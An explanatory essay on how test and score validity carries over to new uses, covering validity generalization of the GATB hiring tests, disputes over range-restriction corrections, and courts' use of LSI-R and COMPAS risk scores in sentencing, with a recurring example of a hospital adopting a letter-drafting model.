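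Cizek's distinction makes it easier to assume, mistakenly, that the meaning of a score is settled and only its use needs defending. DePascale describes how American states have used the same mathematics scores to judge students, teachers, principals and schools. Calling a school ineffective because its students scored badly is both a new use of the scores and a new claim about what they mean. A state that kept its old evidence about meaning and debated only the policy would leave that new claim unexamined.

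Evidence about consequences can sometimes carry over to a new use too. The Center for Assessment's *Face It* argues that people who plan to use a test need to know whether it has a history of causing harm. Shepard adds that some harms are known to affect a whole class of tests, so each new user doesn't have to rediscover them. After Obermeyer and colleagues' study, any hospital offered a score based on past spending has a good reason to compare that score with patients' health before using it.

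Calling this evidence "validity evidence" may affect who gathers it and how seriously people take it. Shepard worried that test makers would study the scientific meaning of a score and leave its application to users, who often lack the skills or money to investigate. DePascale, after 26 years of meetings with both groups, thinks she was right to worry. Pamela Moss once excluded consequences from her definition of validity but later included them, partly because she feared that people would otherwise take them less seriously.

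However, including consequences in the definition of validity hasn't ensured that people study them. *Consequences Validity Evidence* (2016), published more than 25 years after Messick's chapter, reports that recent systematic reviews in health professions education found evidence about consequences in only 5% to 20% of studies, and that this evidence was usually limited in scope and rigour. The figure might have been even lower under a narrower definition.

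The order in which the work is done probably matters more than whether studying consequences is called validation. Cizek would have the hospital in the newspaper example first establish what the summarisation score means for ward notes, and then ask whether to use the model for discharge letters. Shepard warns that investigations that start with what a score means typically never get as far as the consequences of using it. She advises starting with the most important claim, so the hospital would first check whether the letters lead family doctors to give patients the right medicines.

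## Can results from many settings stand in for a test in the new one?

Suppose thirty hospitals already use the same summarisation model to draft discharge letters, and each has published a small study of how often a harmful mistake gets through. A hospital adopting the model could run its own study or rely on the pooled results of those thirty. Employers had the same choice with aptitude tests, and for about fifty years psychologists told them to run their own studies.

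The advice came from a theory called situational specificity. *The impact of research synthesis methods on industrial–organizational psychology* (DeGeest and Schmidt, 2011) dates the theory from about 1925 into the 1970s. According to the theory, two jobs that looked identical could differ between companies in ways that changed how well a test worked, and even a careful study of the duties might miss the difference. The evidence seemed good, since the same kind of test would predict performance well at one company and hardly at all at the next. If the theory was right, no employer could safely borrow results, because it couldn't tell whether the test would fail in its own workplace.

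### Why small studies disagree

In the late 1970s, the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter proposed instead that most of the studies were too small.

If a test's true correlation with job performance were 0.25 at every company, and each company checked it on 75 workers, the standard error of each result would be about 0.11. This comes from the approximation (1 − r²)/√(N − 1), where r is the true correlation and N is the number of workers. About 95% of the companies would then find a correlation between 0.04 and 0.46. One company might drop the test while another came to rely on it, even though it worked equally well at both.

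Researchers made findings look more inconsistent by sorting them into "significant" and "not significant". DeGeest and Schmidt say that in many fields a typical study had only about a 50% chance of detecting a real effect, and that researchers often took a non-significant result to mean no effect. About half the studies would then seem to contradict the other half, even if the effect was the same everywhere.

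DeGeest and Schmidt describe 16 studies of a clerical test at different organisations, with between 30 and 323 people in each. The correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.39, and only half were statistically significant, but sampling error could account for 98% of the variation. After corrections, the average correlation was 0.32 and the estimated standard deviation between organisations was only 0.01. That standard deviation looks too low, because with 16 studies the spread of results is partly due to chance, and the analysis could easily have missed some real differences.

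Better evidence comes from the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), a set of US government job tests. In 1989, a National Research Council committee reviewed 755 validity studies of it in *GATB Validities*. Across all studies, the correlations for the cognitive tests ranged from below −0.20 to above 0.70, and 52% fell between 0.11 and 0.30. Among the 33 studies with more than 300 workers, 85% fell in that range and none was negative. Sampling error would produce this pattern, because it is smaller in larger studies.

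Schmidt et al. (1993) argue that small studies can't measure a test's validity accurately in any one setting, which also weakens the case for testing locally. To estimate a correlation of 0.25 to within 0.05, a company would need about 1,350 workers in the same job, and very few companies have that many.

### How the pooling works

Schmidt and Hunter's method, *validity generalization*, uses a meta-analysis of existing studies to infer a test's validity in a setting nobody has studied. In the newer GATB studies, the average correlation was about 0.20, the standard deviation between studies was about 0.11, and the average study had about 146 workers.

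The researcher averages the correlations, giving larger studies more weight, and then calculates how much they would vary by chance alone. With 146 workers per study, the expected sampling variance is (1 − 0.20²)²/145, or 0.0064. The observed variance is 0.11², or 0.0121. The difference is 0.0057, which is a standard deviation of 0.076. So chance explains just over half of the variance, and the rest may reflect real differences between settings.

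The next step is to correct for unreliable measures of performance. Most of these studies measured performance by supervisors' ratings, and two supervisors often rate the same worker differently. No test can predict that disagreement, so the observed correlation understates how well the test predicts the performance being rated. Dividing the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability (1 would mean perfect agreement) removes the estimated effect of the disagreement.

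The researcher may also correct for *range restriction*. A study of current employees leaves out everyone the company turned away. If the company tended to hire high scorers, its workers' scores will vary less than applicants' scores, which lowers the correlation between scores and performance. An employer wants to know how well the test predicts performance among applicants, so the researcher scales the correlation up, using the ratio of the spread of scores among workers to the spread among applicants.

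Both corrections make sense in principle, but the size of each depends on a number that researchers often have to assume, and the committee and Hunter assumed different numbers.

| | Committee | Hunter |
|---|---|---|
| Observed average | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Assumed reliability of ratings | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| After correcting for reliability | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Assumed ratio of workers' to applicants' spread | No correction | 0.80 |
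| After correcting for range restriction | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Total increase | 12% | 61% |

Finally, the researcher calculates the *90% credibility value*, the correlation that nine in ten settings should exceed. If the true correlations follow a normal curve, this value lies 1.28 standard deviations below the average. Without corrections, it is 0.20 − 1.28 × 0.076, or 0.10. The corrections increase both the average and the standard deviation, so the value becomes about 0.12 under the committee's assumptions and 0.17 under Hunter's. An employer who can accept the lower figure has some reason to use the test without a local study, if its own setting resembles those in the pool.

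### A test for 12,000 jobs

The US Employment Service, which matches job seekers with employers, had developed the GATB to build a separate set of tests for each of many jobs. Hunter's meta-analysis pooled 515 studies of 38,620 workers, carried out between 1945 and 1980, and sorted all jobs into five families. On the basis of this work, the Employment Service claimed that the test was valid for all 12,000 jobs in the US economy, although researchers had studied only about 500 of them.

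*The VG-GATB Program*, from the National Academies, describes how the service wanted its local offices to work. Nearly everyone looking for a job would take the test. When an employer reported a vacancy, staff would assign it to a job family and search the files, starting with the highest score in that family. Forty states had introduced some version of this by the time of the review. One report promoting it suggested that the service could help raise the productivity of American industry by $50 to $100 billion in the coming year, a claim the committee attributed to an enthusiast's exaggeration.

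The committee had 264 newer studies that Hunter hadn't used, covering another 38,521 workers. In these, all three groups of aptitudes predicted performance less well.

| Aptitudes | Average correlation, 515 older studies | Average correlation, 264 newer studies |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Perceptual | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Psychomotor | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The committee couldn't explain the decline and wrote that "the validity drop remains a mystery." The newer studies used on-the-job measures, mainly supervisors' ratings, just as often as the older ones. The decline also appeared within job families, so a different mix of jobs wasn't the cause. Range restriction was slightly milder in the newer studies, which should have raised the correlations. More of the newer studies included Black workers, for whom the correlations were lower, but this could explain little of the decline. Some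 people blamed combining workers from several employers, but analysing each employer separately gave essentially the same averages.

Hunter had reported an average validity of 0.47 for the cognitive tests, while the committee's figure for the newer studies was 0.22. Most of the gap comes from the assumptions behind the corrections. If we apply the committee's 12% correction to the older uncorrected average of 0.25, we get 0.28, so the corrections explain 0.19 of the gap and the newer data explain 0.06. If we switch to the newer data first, the corrections explain about 0.16 and the data about 0.09.

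(The 61% increase in the earlier table would raise 0.25 only to 0.40. It reflects the committee's estimate of Hunter's ratio, 0.80, but Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, say that he reported a ratio of 0.67, which gives a larger increase.)

The committee objected to Hunter's assumptions about the reliability of supervisors' ratings and about who applies for each job. Only four GATB studies had measured how well different supervisors agreed. Hunter took his reliability of 0.60 from the wider literature, and the committee thought 0.80 a safer guess. No study had data on applicants, so he treated the whole US workforce as the applicant pool for every job. Few graduates apply for minimum-wage work and few school leavers apply to be middle managers, so real applicants for a job are more alike than the workforce as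 a whole, and his correction for range restriction was probably too large. The committee accepted that range restriction existed but preferred not to correct for it without data on its size.

The National Academies' *Central Recommendations* is more favourable to validity generalization than these criticisms might suggest. It accepts that validities found for some jobs should roughly hold for similar, unstudied jobs. It puts the average validity across all 755 studies at about 0.30 after correction, with about 90% of the studied jobs between 0.2 and 0.4. (These figures are somewhat higher than 0.22 partly because they include the older studies, and apparently also because they use the combination of aptitudes that suits each job family.) But it leaves open whether the other 11,500 jobs have the same range, because there was too little information about how the 500 studied jobs compared with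 them. It also calls for continuing studies of different jobs and of the same job at different times.

A correlation of 0.30 is useful but leaves a lot of room for error. In the committee's illustration, a majority-group applicant who scores at the 84th percentile of that group has about a 60% chance of being a better-than-average worker, and one at the 16th percentile has about a 40% chance. An office that always starts with the highest scores will therefore pass over many people who would have done the job well.

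### When somebody checked the forecast

A forecast for an unstudied job is testable, and at least two groups of researchers tested one.

The State of Virginia sponsored a study of sewing machine operators at five clothing plants. The committee considered it the only rigorous one of the five pilot studies it reviewed. The researchers gave the GATB to 751 new employees before they started work, and the company didn't use the scores in hiring. The scores ran from 1 to 99, so there was no sign of range restriction, and the researchers measured output from production records rather than supervisors' opinions. The study therefore measured fairly directly what the corrections are supposed to estimate. The average correlation was about 0.20. Hunter's analysis had estimated 0.50 for this job family, while the committee's estimate from the newer studies was 0.25.

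*A Concurrent Validation Study of The United States Employment Service's Validity Generalization* (Hoover, 1987) tested 219 clerical employees at a bank. The Employment Service had estimated a true validity of 0.53 for their job family. The observed correlation between test scores and supervisors' overall ratings was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.30. Applying the full 61% increase raises the correlation only to 0.26 and the top of the interval to 0.48. The study is too small to show whether the test is modestly useful or nearly useless, but it makes 0.53 look unlikely.

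These are only two studies, but they cover the two job families that dominate the GATB research. Both suggest that the test predicted performance in places where nobody had tried it, but much less well than the Employment Service said it would.

An employer can also combine the pooled evidence with a small study of its own. The pooled studies predict a correlation of 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.076 between settings. Suppose a company tests 75 workers and finds a correlation of 0.02, with a standard error of about 0.11. If each figure gets a weight equal to one over its variance, the best estimate is 0.14. The company should be less optimistic than before, but it needn't abandon the test, even though its own result alone suggests that the test is worthless there. This calculation assumes that the company is typical of the settings in the pool. A company with very unusual jobs should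 give its own result more weight.

The hospital considering the thirty studies would have to make the same assumption. Also, while the GATB stayed much the same from one workplace to another, hospitals may use different prompts, search tools and arrangements for human review. If so, the average of their results may not describe any one configuration. Even if they all use the same configuration, a model update can make all thirty studies out of date at once. The hospital would need to group the studies by configuration before pooling them, and might find that only three or four matched its own.

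### The dispute over range restriction

Hunter's corrections remained in use long after 1989. In 1998 he and Schmidt published a widely cited summary of hiring methods that gave the validity of cognitive ability tests as 0.51. That figure came from GATB studies of medium-complexity jobs, where the average observed validity was 0.28. Correcting for reliability raised it to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction then raised it to 0.51.

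Sackett and colleagues accept the first increase and reject the second. They argue that the right increase depends on how the people in a study got their jobs. If a company hires the half of its applicants who score highest on a test, the spread of scores among those it hires is only 0.60 of the spread among applicants, and the correct increase is about 67%. But about 80% of the GATB studies tested people who already had the job and whom the company had chosen some other way, such as by interview. Hiring by interview narrows the spread of test scores only to the extent that interviews and tests favour the same people. If the two correlate at 0.50 and the company hires 30% of applicants, the spread falls to about 0.90 of that among applicants, and the correct increase is about 10%.

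Hunter's ratio of 0.67 is possible only if nearly every company chose its staff by a method that correlated at 0.80 or more with the GATB and rejected almost all applicants. Sackett and colleagues find this implausible, and they report a ratio of 0.94 for the 264 newer studies.

Many meta-analyses had a related flaw. Researchers measured range restriction in the few studies with data on applicants, where it tends to be severe, and applied the result to every study. One analysis of European research estimated it from 20 of 120 studies, although 78% of the studies had tested current employees. Together, the analysis's corrections raised the average validity from 0.29 to 0.62. Sackett and colleagues removed the range restriction corrections, combined the American and European evidence, and arrived at 0.31 for cognitive ability. Structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions,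 ranked first in their revised list of hiring methods.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenged the case against correcting studies of current employees for range restriction. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, objected that a lack of data on applicants doesn't show that there was no restriction. They also argued that one rule can't suit both cognitive and personality tests, because workers' scores typically have 70% to 80% of the applicants' spread on cognitive tests but over 90% on personality tests. Finally, they pointed out that companies increasingly compare a new assessment with an older one of the same kind, in which case the two may correlate strongly and the restriction could be large.

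Oh and colleagues also doubt that studies of applicants and studies of current employees suffer from different amounts of restriction. They cite older meta-analyses in which both designs gave similar correlations, and Morris (2023), who thinks it is unclear whether the amounts differ, in *Meta-Analysis in Organizational Research*. They would estimate the spread of applicants' scores from national data on job applicants, then reduce it because people who apply for the same job resemble each other. In one study of cognitive tests, the appropriate reduction was about 10%.

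In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, Sackett and colleagues replied that they support correction whenever the necessary information exists. Their advice was meant for meta-analyses, whose source studies often don't say how the employees were originally chosen. In *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems*, they repeated that the correction is sound in principle.

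Sackett and colleagues have the better case on the GATB. Its studies of applicants gave much the same correlations as its studies of employees, but employers didn't see the applicants' scores, so neither kind of study involved hiring by the test. We therefore can't infer anything from the similarity about studies in which employers did use the scores. Oh and colleagues are more persuasive about future studies, especially where a company replaces one cognitive test with another. Their proposal to adjust national data seems better than assuming no range restriction, as long as the data come from real applicants.

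The two sides disagree about how high the average validity is, and neither is arguing for a return to situational specificity. The difference still matters to an employer deciding whether a test is worth its cost, because a test with a validity of 0.51 explains about 26% of the variation in performance, while one with a validity of 0.31 explains about 10%. Sackett and colleagues list the observed average separately from each correction, and anyone who borrows a pooled result should ask for the same breakdown.

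### Borrowing from one similar job

Sometimes the only evidence is one good study of a job much like the new one. The Uniform Guidelines, the US government's 1978 rules on hiring tests, allow an employer to rely on a study from elsewhere under certain conditions. One condition is that job analyses show that workers in both places perform substantially the same major work behaviours.

For example, an airline might want to use a test that a bank has validated for its telephone staff. Analysts would list the main duties of the job at both companies, such as looking up accounts, explaining charges and calming angry callers. If the lists matched closely, the airline would adopt the bank's result.

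This assumes that how well the test works depends on the listed duties and little on anything else, such as training and supervision. The GATB results give some reason to doubt that. In the family of set-up and precision jobs, the cognitive tests' average correlation was 0.34 in the older studies and 0.16 in the newer ones. A shared job category clearly isn't enough to predict how well a test will work, though a detailed comparison of duties should do better because those families are broad.

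It also assumes that both companies mean the same thing by good performance. Even people within one company may disagree about this. At the bank in Hoover's study, two people independently rated how much work each teller did, and the reliability of their ratings was only 0.35. Hoover suspected that branch managers gave more weight to selling the bank's services, while the tellers' supervisors cared more about accuracy. If the bank in the example rates its telephone staff on accuracy and the airline counts calls per hour, the bank's result may not apply to the airline even though the duties are identical.

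Similarity between the jobs also can't make up for a small study. If the bank tested only 75 people, an airline that relies on the bank's result also takes on all of its sampling error. Pooling results from many settings reduces that error, which is its main advantage over using the result from one setting.

### Adding up the parts of a job

A new job may not closely match any job already studied but still consist of familiar tasks. *Synthetic validity* is a method of predicting how well a test will work for such a job. Researchers break many jobs into components, measure how strongly test scores correlate with performance on each component, and combine the correlations, weighting each by the component's importance in the new job.

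Suppose a test of clerical speed correlates at 0.30 with performance in data entry and 0.10 with performance in customer service, and that the two kinds of performance correlate with each other at 0.40. A new job gives data entry a weight of 0.8 and customer service a weight of 0.2. With both kinds of performance on the same standardised scale, the predicted validity is:

(0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10) / √(0.8² + 0.2² + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.40) = 0.29

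If the weights are swapped, the prediction falls to 0.16. An employer can therefore get a separate estimate for each job without testing anyone in it, which is attractive for a small company or a job that doesn't exist yet.

The method needs each component to mean the same thing wherever it occurs. Customer service in a shop may need different abilities from those needed in a debt collection office, and then 0.10 would be wrong for at least one of them. The weights also have to be right, but they usually come from the judgement of people who know the job. The formula also treats overall performance as a weighted sum, so strength in one component can make up for weakness in another.

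This last assumption would cause the most trouble for the hospital. The hospital could divide a discharge letter into the list of medicines, the account of the stay and the plan for follow-up, and look for existing results on each. But if the model gets a dose wrong, a family doctor who follows the letter may harm the patient, even if the rest of the letter is excellent. The hospital would need to know how often all the important parts of a letter are right at once, and it can't work this out from the average score for each part.

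## What happened when tools for managing offenders were used to sentence them?

The GATB spread to thousands of new jobs but was still used to predict who would work well. American courts still used reoffending scores to predict reoffending, and in much the same people, but for a different decision. Prison and probation staff had used the scores to decide how to manage people after sentencing, and judges began to use them when choosing the sentence.

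Using these tools for sentencing can go wrong in two ways. In a failure of prediction, the forecast is wrong, perhaps because the developers studied a different population. In a failure of fit, the forecast may be right but is a poor reason for the decision based on it. More data on reoffending can expose a failure of prediction, but it can't make the forecast a better reason for the decision.

### What the scores were for

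Two of the most popular tools are the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), developed in 1995, and COMPAS, developed in 1998. A probation officer fills in the LSI-R, which covers ten areas of a person's life, including criminal history, work, money, family, friends and drug use. Some items come from records, but for many others the officer judges how much the person needs to improve. COMPAS uses the person's criminal file and an interview. It gives separate scores from one to ten for the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently.

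In *Punishing Risk* (2018), the law professor Erin Collins connects such tools to risk-needs-responsivity, a theory of rehabilitation. Under this theory, prison and probation services should give the most help to the people most likely to reoffend. This help should address causes that can change, such as addiction, in a way that suits the person. In a meta-analysis Collins cites, correctional programmes cut reoffending by 19% among high-risk people but raised it by 4% among low-risk people. The usual explanation is that low-risk people pick up attitudes from high-risk ones, and that strict programmes disrupt the jobs and friendships that had kept them out of trouble.

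Suppose 60% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers would reoffend without a programme. If the percentages in the meta-analysis are relative changes, giving 100 places to high scorers would prevent about 11 of them from reoffending, while giving the same places to low scorers would add about one reoffender. A probation service can therefore do a lot of good with scores that rank people correctly, even if it doesn't know how much punishment each person deserves.

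D.A. Andrews and James Bonta, who wrote the LSI-R, knew that someone might want to use it for more than managing offenders. Their manual warns that it "was never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty". Standard 1.3 calls for this kind of warning from test developers. If we apply the same *Standards* to the courts, it was up to them to justify the new use.

### What the courts allowed

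The Indiana Supreme Court's *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010) quotes that warning but still approves using the LSI-R at sentencing. Malenchik, who was 20, had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. His LSI-R score of 41 put him in the high-risk category. The trial judge mentioned the score twice and sentenced him to six years, with two suspended.

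One of the judge's remarks shows how close the old and new uses can be. The court reporter's transcript lacks punctuation, so the Supreme Court couldn't tell which of two things the judge meant. He may have said that Malenchik's risk of reoffending was quite high according to the LSI-R, which would be a reason to lock him up. Or he may have said that, according to the LSI-R, there were a number of things "we need to do", which would be a reason to treat him.

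The court upheld the sentence, finding that it rested on other evidence, such as Malenchik's criminal record. It also encouraged judges to consider such scores in future, because research had found them "statistically valid, reliable, and effective in forecasting recidivism". That is mostly evidence that the scores predict reoffending. The court did cite one finding more relevant to sentencing, that low-risk offenders should generally stay out of residential programmes. This supports using a low score to keep somebody out of an institution, but it doesn't show that a high score is a good reason to put somebody in one.

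The same rule can work against defendants with low scores. Case Clips' *J.S. v. State* (2010) summarises a companion case decided the same day, in which a man convicted of child molesting complained that the trial court had not treated his relatively low LSI-R score as a mitigating circumstance. Under *Malenchik*, a score can be neither a mitigating nor an aggravating circumstance.

Six years later, the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) dealt with COMPAS. Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. He scored high on all three COMPAS scales. The sentencing judge received these scores in a report which stated that they were not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender went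 to prison. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis argued that using the score had denied him due process. The court disagreed, partly because the judge later said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. But the court set stricter conditions than Indiana had.

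| | Indiana (LSI-R) | Wisconsin (COMPAS) |
|---|---|---|
| The score may help a judge decide | Whether to suspend all or part of a sentence, the terms of probation, and whether to use a treatment programme | Whether to divert a low-risk person from prison, whether the community can supervise somebody safely, and the terms of supervision |
| The score may not | Count as an aggravating or mitigating circumstance, or set the length of the sentence | Determine whether somebody goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or be the deciding factor on safe supervision |
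| Main safeguard | The judge weighs the score with other evidence | The judge gives independent reasons for the sentence, and every report with a COMPAS score carries written warnings |

Judges in Wisconsin must receive five warnings about COMPAS scores. The first is that the developer, Northpointe, keeps the weighting of the factors secret. The second is that the scores identify groups of high-risk people, not particular high-risk individuals. The third is that some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. The fourth is that the tool compares people with a national sample, and nobody had completed a study checking it on a Wisconsin population when the court ruled. The fifth is that Northpointe didn't design COMPAS for sentencing.

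All but the last of these warnings concern the prediction or how to read it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court said that a good Wisconsin study would allow the state to remove or rewrite the warning about the national sample. Such a study would not address the last warning. The court recognised this problem, and called using the score to set the length and severity of a sentence "a poor fit". A sentence is also supposed to deter other people and punish what the offender has already done, and a forecast of the offender's future behaviour does not help with either.

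The judges had trouble understanding COMPAS. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief explaining the tool, but the court refused over her objection.

### Collins's "off-label" argument

Doctors prescribe a drug "off label" when they use it to treat a condition that regulators haven't approved it for. Collins argues that judges do something similar when they use risk scores in sentencing. She accepts that off-label use can be beneficial, at least in medicine, so her argument depends on three things that change when a score moves into the courtroom: the decision, the theory of punishment that supports it, and the consequences for the offender.

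Scores that once informed how to carry out a punishment a judge had already chosen now inform how much to punish. Both courts tried to avoid this change by barring judges from using scores to decide the length or severity of a sentence, while allowing scores to influence where somebody serves it. Collins rightly replies that this distinction fails, because almost everybody would agree that prison is more severe than probation. A Wisconsin judge may not use a score to determine whether somebody goes to prison but may use it to help assess whether that person would be safe in the community, which is nearly the same question for someone eligible for probation.

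The rule that a score must not be the deciding factor is also hard to enforce, since only the judge knows how much the score mattered. Loomis's judge said it had made no difference. Collins describes another Wisconsin case, in which Paul Zilly pleaded guilty to stealing a lawnmower and the prosecutor recommended a year in jail. The judge called Zilly's COMPAS scores "about as bad as it could be" and sentenced him to two years in prison. After Zilly appealed, the judge cut the sentence by six months, to 18 months, and said he would probably have chosen that length without the scores.

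Using these tools for sentencing changes the theory of punishment from rehabilitation to incapacitation, which means preventing crime by locking up the people who might commit it. A probation service measures risk to reduce it, but a judge who chooses prison because of a high score is mainly trying to contain the risk, whether or not anything in prison will reduce it.

The same score can therefore have opposite consequences for the offender. A man of 19 might have no job, an early first arrest and a record of breaking the terms of his probation. Wisconsin's own guidance says that somebody like this will score medium or high on the COMPAS violence scale even if he has never committed a violent offence. If the forecast is correct, and people like him do commit more violence than average, his probation officer might respond with job training and more frequent meetings, but a judge might send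 him to prison. His unemployment would then have contributed to a harsher sentence instead of getting him help.

The score is equally accurate in both uses, so the only problem is that it is unsuited to sentencing, partly because of how the tools developed. According to Collins, the designers of parole tools in the 1970s deliberately left out characteristics that offenders weren't responsible for, such as race and gender, and later dropped education and employment because they were heavily correlated with race. Later tools included education and employment because programmes could help offenders with them. This made sense for planning treatment, but it meant that judges then received scores based partly on problems the offender needed help with.

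Collins also points out that most of these tools predict any new offence, however minor, and that some count an arrest even if no charge follows. So somebody who is likely to shoplift again but unlikely to hurt anyone may get a high score. This matters more to a judge considering years in prison to protect the public than to a probation officer, who can offer help with shoplifting too. COMPAS partly avoids this by scoring violent reoffending separately.

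It is less clear whether COMPAS also fails at prediction. A 2007 review for California's prison service found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there, but the state's 2010 validation study described it as reliable. In that study, the general scale reached the conventional standard of 0.70, but the violence scale did not. A New York study reported 71% accuracy. The news organisation ProPublica found that in Broward County, Florida, COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe disputed this.

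A published rebuttal that Collins cites objected that ProPublica had tested COMPAS on people awaiting trial, although its developers had built it for people under supervision after their cases had been decided. If that objection is sound, courts should also be more cautious about using the tool before sentencing.

### Do judges predict risk anyway?

Defenders of the scores reply that judges have always tried to guess who will reoffend, and that without a score they would have only their guess to rely on. Eaglin (2017), in *Constructing Recidivism Risk*, summarises their argument that the tools predict reoffending more objectively and consistently than judges do, so using them should make sentences more accurate. Unlike a judge's guess, a fixed formula also gives two people with the same answers the same score in any courtroom.

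Part of this argument is hard to dispute. Indiana's sentencing law already tells judges to consider whether a defendant is unlikely to commit another crime, and if judges are going to consider risk, a more accurate estimate is preferable. The argument also weakens the objection that COMPAS describes groups and not individuals, because a judge who relies on experience is comparing the defendant with a group too, the defendants who came before.

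The evidence that formulas predict reoffending better than people is not decisive. The Indiana Supreme Court quotes a claim that the tools predict better than the clinical judgement of officers, but that doesn't show they predict better than a judge who has heard the whole case. Collins cites a 2018 study in which people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. Abrahamson mentions another in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests did just as well as COMPAS. These results don't show that judges predict better than COMPAS, but they suggest that it adds little accuracy over untrained people or a much simpler model.

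This reply deals mainly with prediction. Even with a more accurate forecast, a judge must still decide how much weight to give it against what the offender deserves. Defenders need a theory of punishment to settle that, and *Assessing Risk* describes the one they usually adopt, Norval Morris's "limiting retributivism". Under this theory, what offenders deserve sets only an upper limit on their punishment, and below that limit a judge may consider practical matters such as risk.

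This is the best answer to the problem of fit, because a high score cannot lengthen a sentence beyond what the person deserves. How much it protects people depends on where the limit is. Loomis faced a maximum of 17 and a half years for two offences that the court described as less severe than the other charges. If the legal maximum is the only limit, a judge could add several years because of a high score and still be well below it.

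### What happened to sentences in Virginia

In 1994, Virginia abolished parole and expected violent offenders to spend longer in prison. It adopted risk assessment to make room by sending fewer nonviolent offenders there. Courts across the state began using the scores in the early 2000s. The guidelines recommended that nonviolent offenders with low scores avoid jail or prison, and allowed longer sentences for sex offenders with high scores. Judges could ignore the recommendations.

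Virginia built its tool specifically for sentencing, so it wasn't repurposed. It is still a useful comparison, because any failures there can't have come from using a tool designed for probation officers.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, first checked whether judges paid attention to the scores. They compared people who scored just below a cutoff with people just above it, who had nearly the same risk but received different recommendations. Nonviolent offenders just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders just above their cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up, and their sentences were 34% longer. The scores clearly influenced sentences, although judges diverted fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders the guidelines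 recommended for diversion.

To find the policy's overall effect, the researchers compared changes in sentences for offenders it covered with changes for those it didn't. For nonviolent offenders, the net effect on both imprisonment and sentence length was close to zero, because judges had shifted prison time from low scorers to high scorers. If the scores had helped judges imprison the people most likely to reoffend, this shift should have reduced crime, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

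Weak prediction may be part of the explanation. Even under ideal conditions, the researchers' models explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended, though both the official score and one the researchers built could still sort many defendants into higher- and lower-risk groups. The researchers also considered whether prison had made high scorers more likely to reoffend, cancelling out the benefit of locking them up, but their evidence suggested that prison made them less likely to do so for up to seven years after sentencing.

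They put more weight on a conflict over age. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the risk score. Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less to blame. A judge who spares a 20-year-old with a high score may therefore agree with the forecast but not think it justifies prison.

After judges began receiving the scores, the chance of imprisonment for young defendants rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, and their sentences by 12%. If judges had followed every recommendation, these increases would have been about four times as large, at 15 points and 53%, according to the researchers' simulations. A more accurate tool wouldn't resolve this conflict and might make it worse, since age is one of the best predictors of crime.

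Across the state, the researchers found no evidence that the scores had widened the sentencing gap between Black and white defendants, though they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in sentence length. The gap widened in the courts that responded most to the scores. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges in those courts were also more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score. An audit of the tool alone would have missed this difference in leniency.

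Risk scores didn't lead to more imprisonment in Virginia, although Collins feared they could. The tool for sex offenders could only justify longer sentences, yet their sentences became shorter on average. The researchers suggest that a low score may have given judges political cover to be lenient, since they could point to it if the person reoffended. However, Virginia's experience is only weak evidence about other states, because Virginia introduced its tool for nonviolent offenders to send fewer people to prison, while other states often give judges a score without saying what to do with it.

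In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac again found no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in imprisonment. They calculated that if judges had strictly followed the recommendations, imprisonment would have fallen, but young people would have received longer sentences. Virginia could therefore have achieved the reduction it hoped for only if judges had given up leniency toward young people, a principle many of them seem to hold.

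### A federal prison score in the pandemic

PATTERN, a federal tool for assessing prisoners, acquired a new use within about a year of its creation. The First Step Act of 2018 required a system for assessing the risks and needs of federal prisoners, so that prisons could direct them to programmes that would reduce reoffending and offer incentives for taking part. Consultants for the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, completed PATTERN in July 2019 to meet that requirement. The institute's *Predicting Recidivism* describes it as a measure of the risk that people will commit crimes once they leave federal custody.

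On 26 March 2020, Attorney General William Barr told the Bureau of Prisons to move some prisoners to home confinement. His memo, the Department of Justice's *Prioritization of Home Confinement As Appropriate in Response to COVID-19 Pandemic*, lists the factors officials should weigh, including age and vulnerability to the virus, the security level of the prison, the prisoner's conduct there, and the PATTERN score. By 5 April, the Bureau had increased home confinement by more than 40%.

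Critics objected in a *Letter to Attorney General Barr* that this was not PATTERN's intended use, and that only people with a "minimum" score would get priority. They also warned that the tool would likely perpetuate racial disparities.

The new use had some justification, because officials had to consider public safety and a forecast of crime after release is relevant to it. The forecast may overstate the danger of home confinement, because people there are still in custody and under supervision. But the people least likely to commit crimes after release are probably also among the least likely to do so in home confinement.

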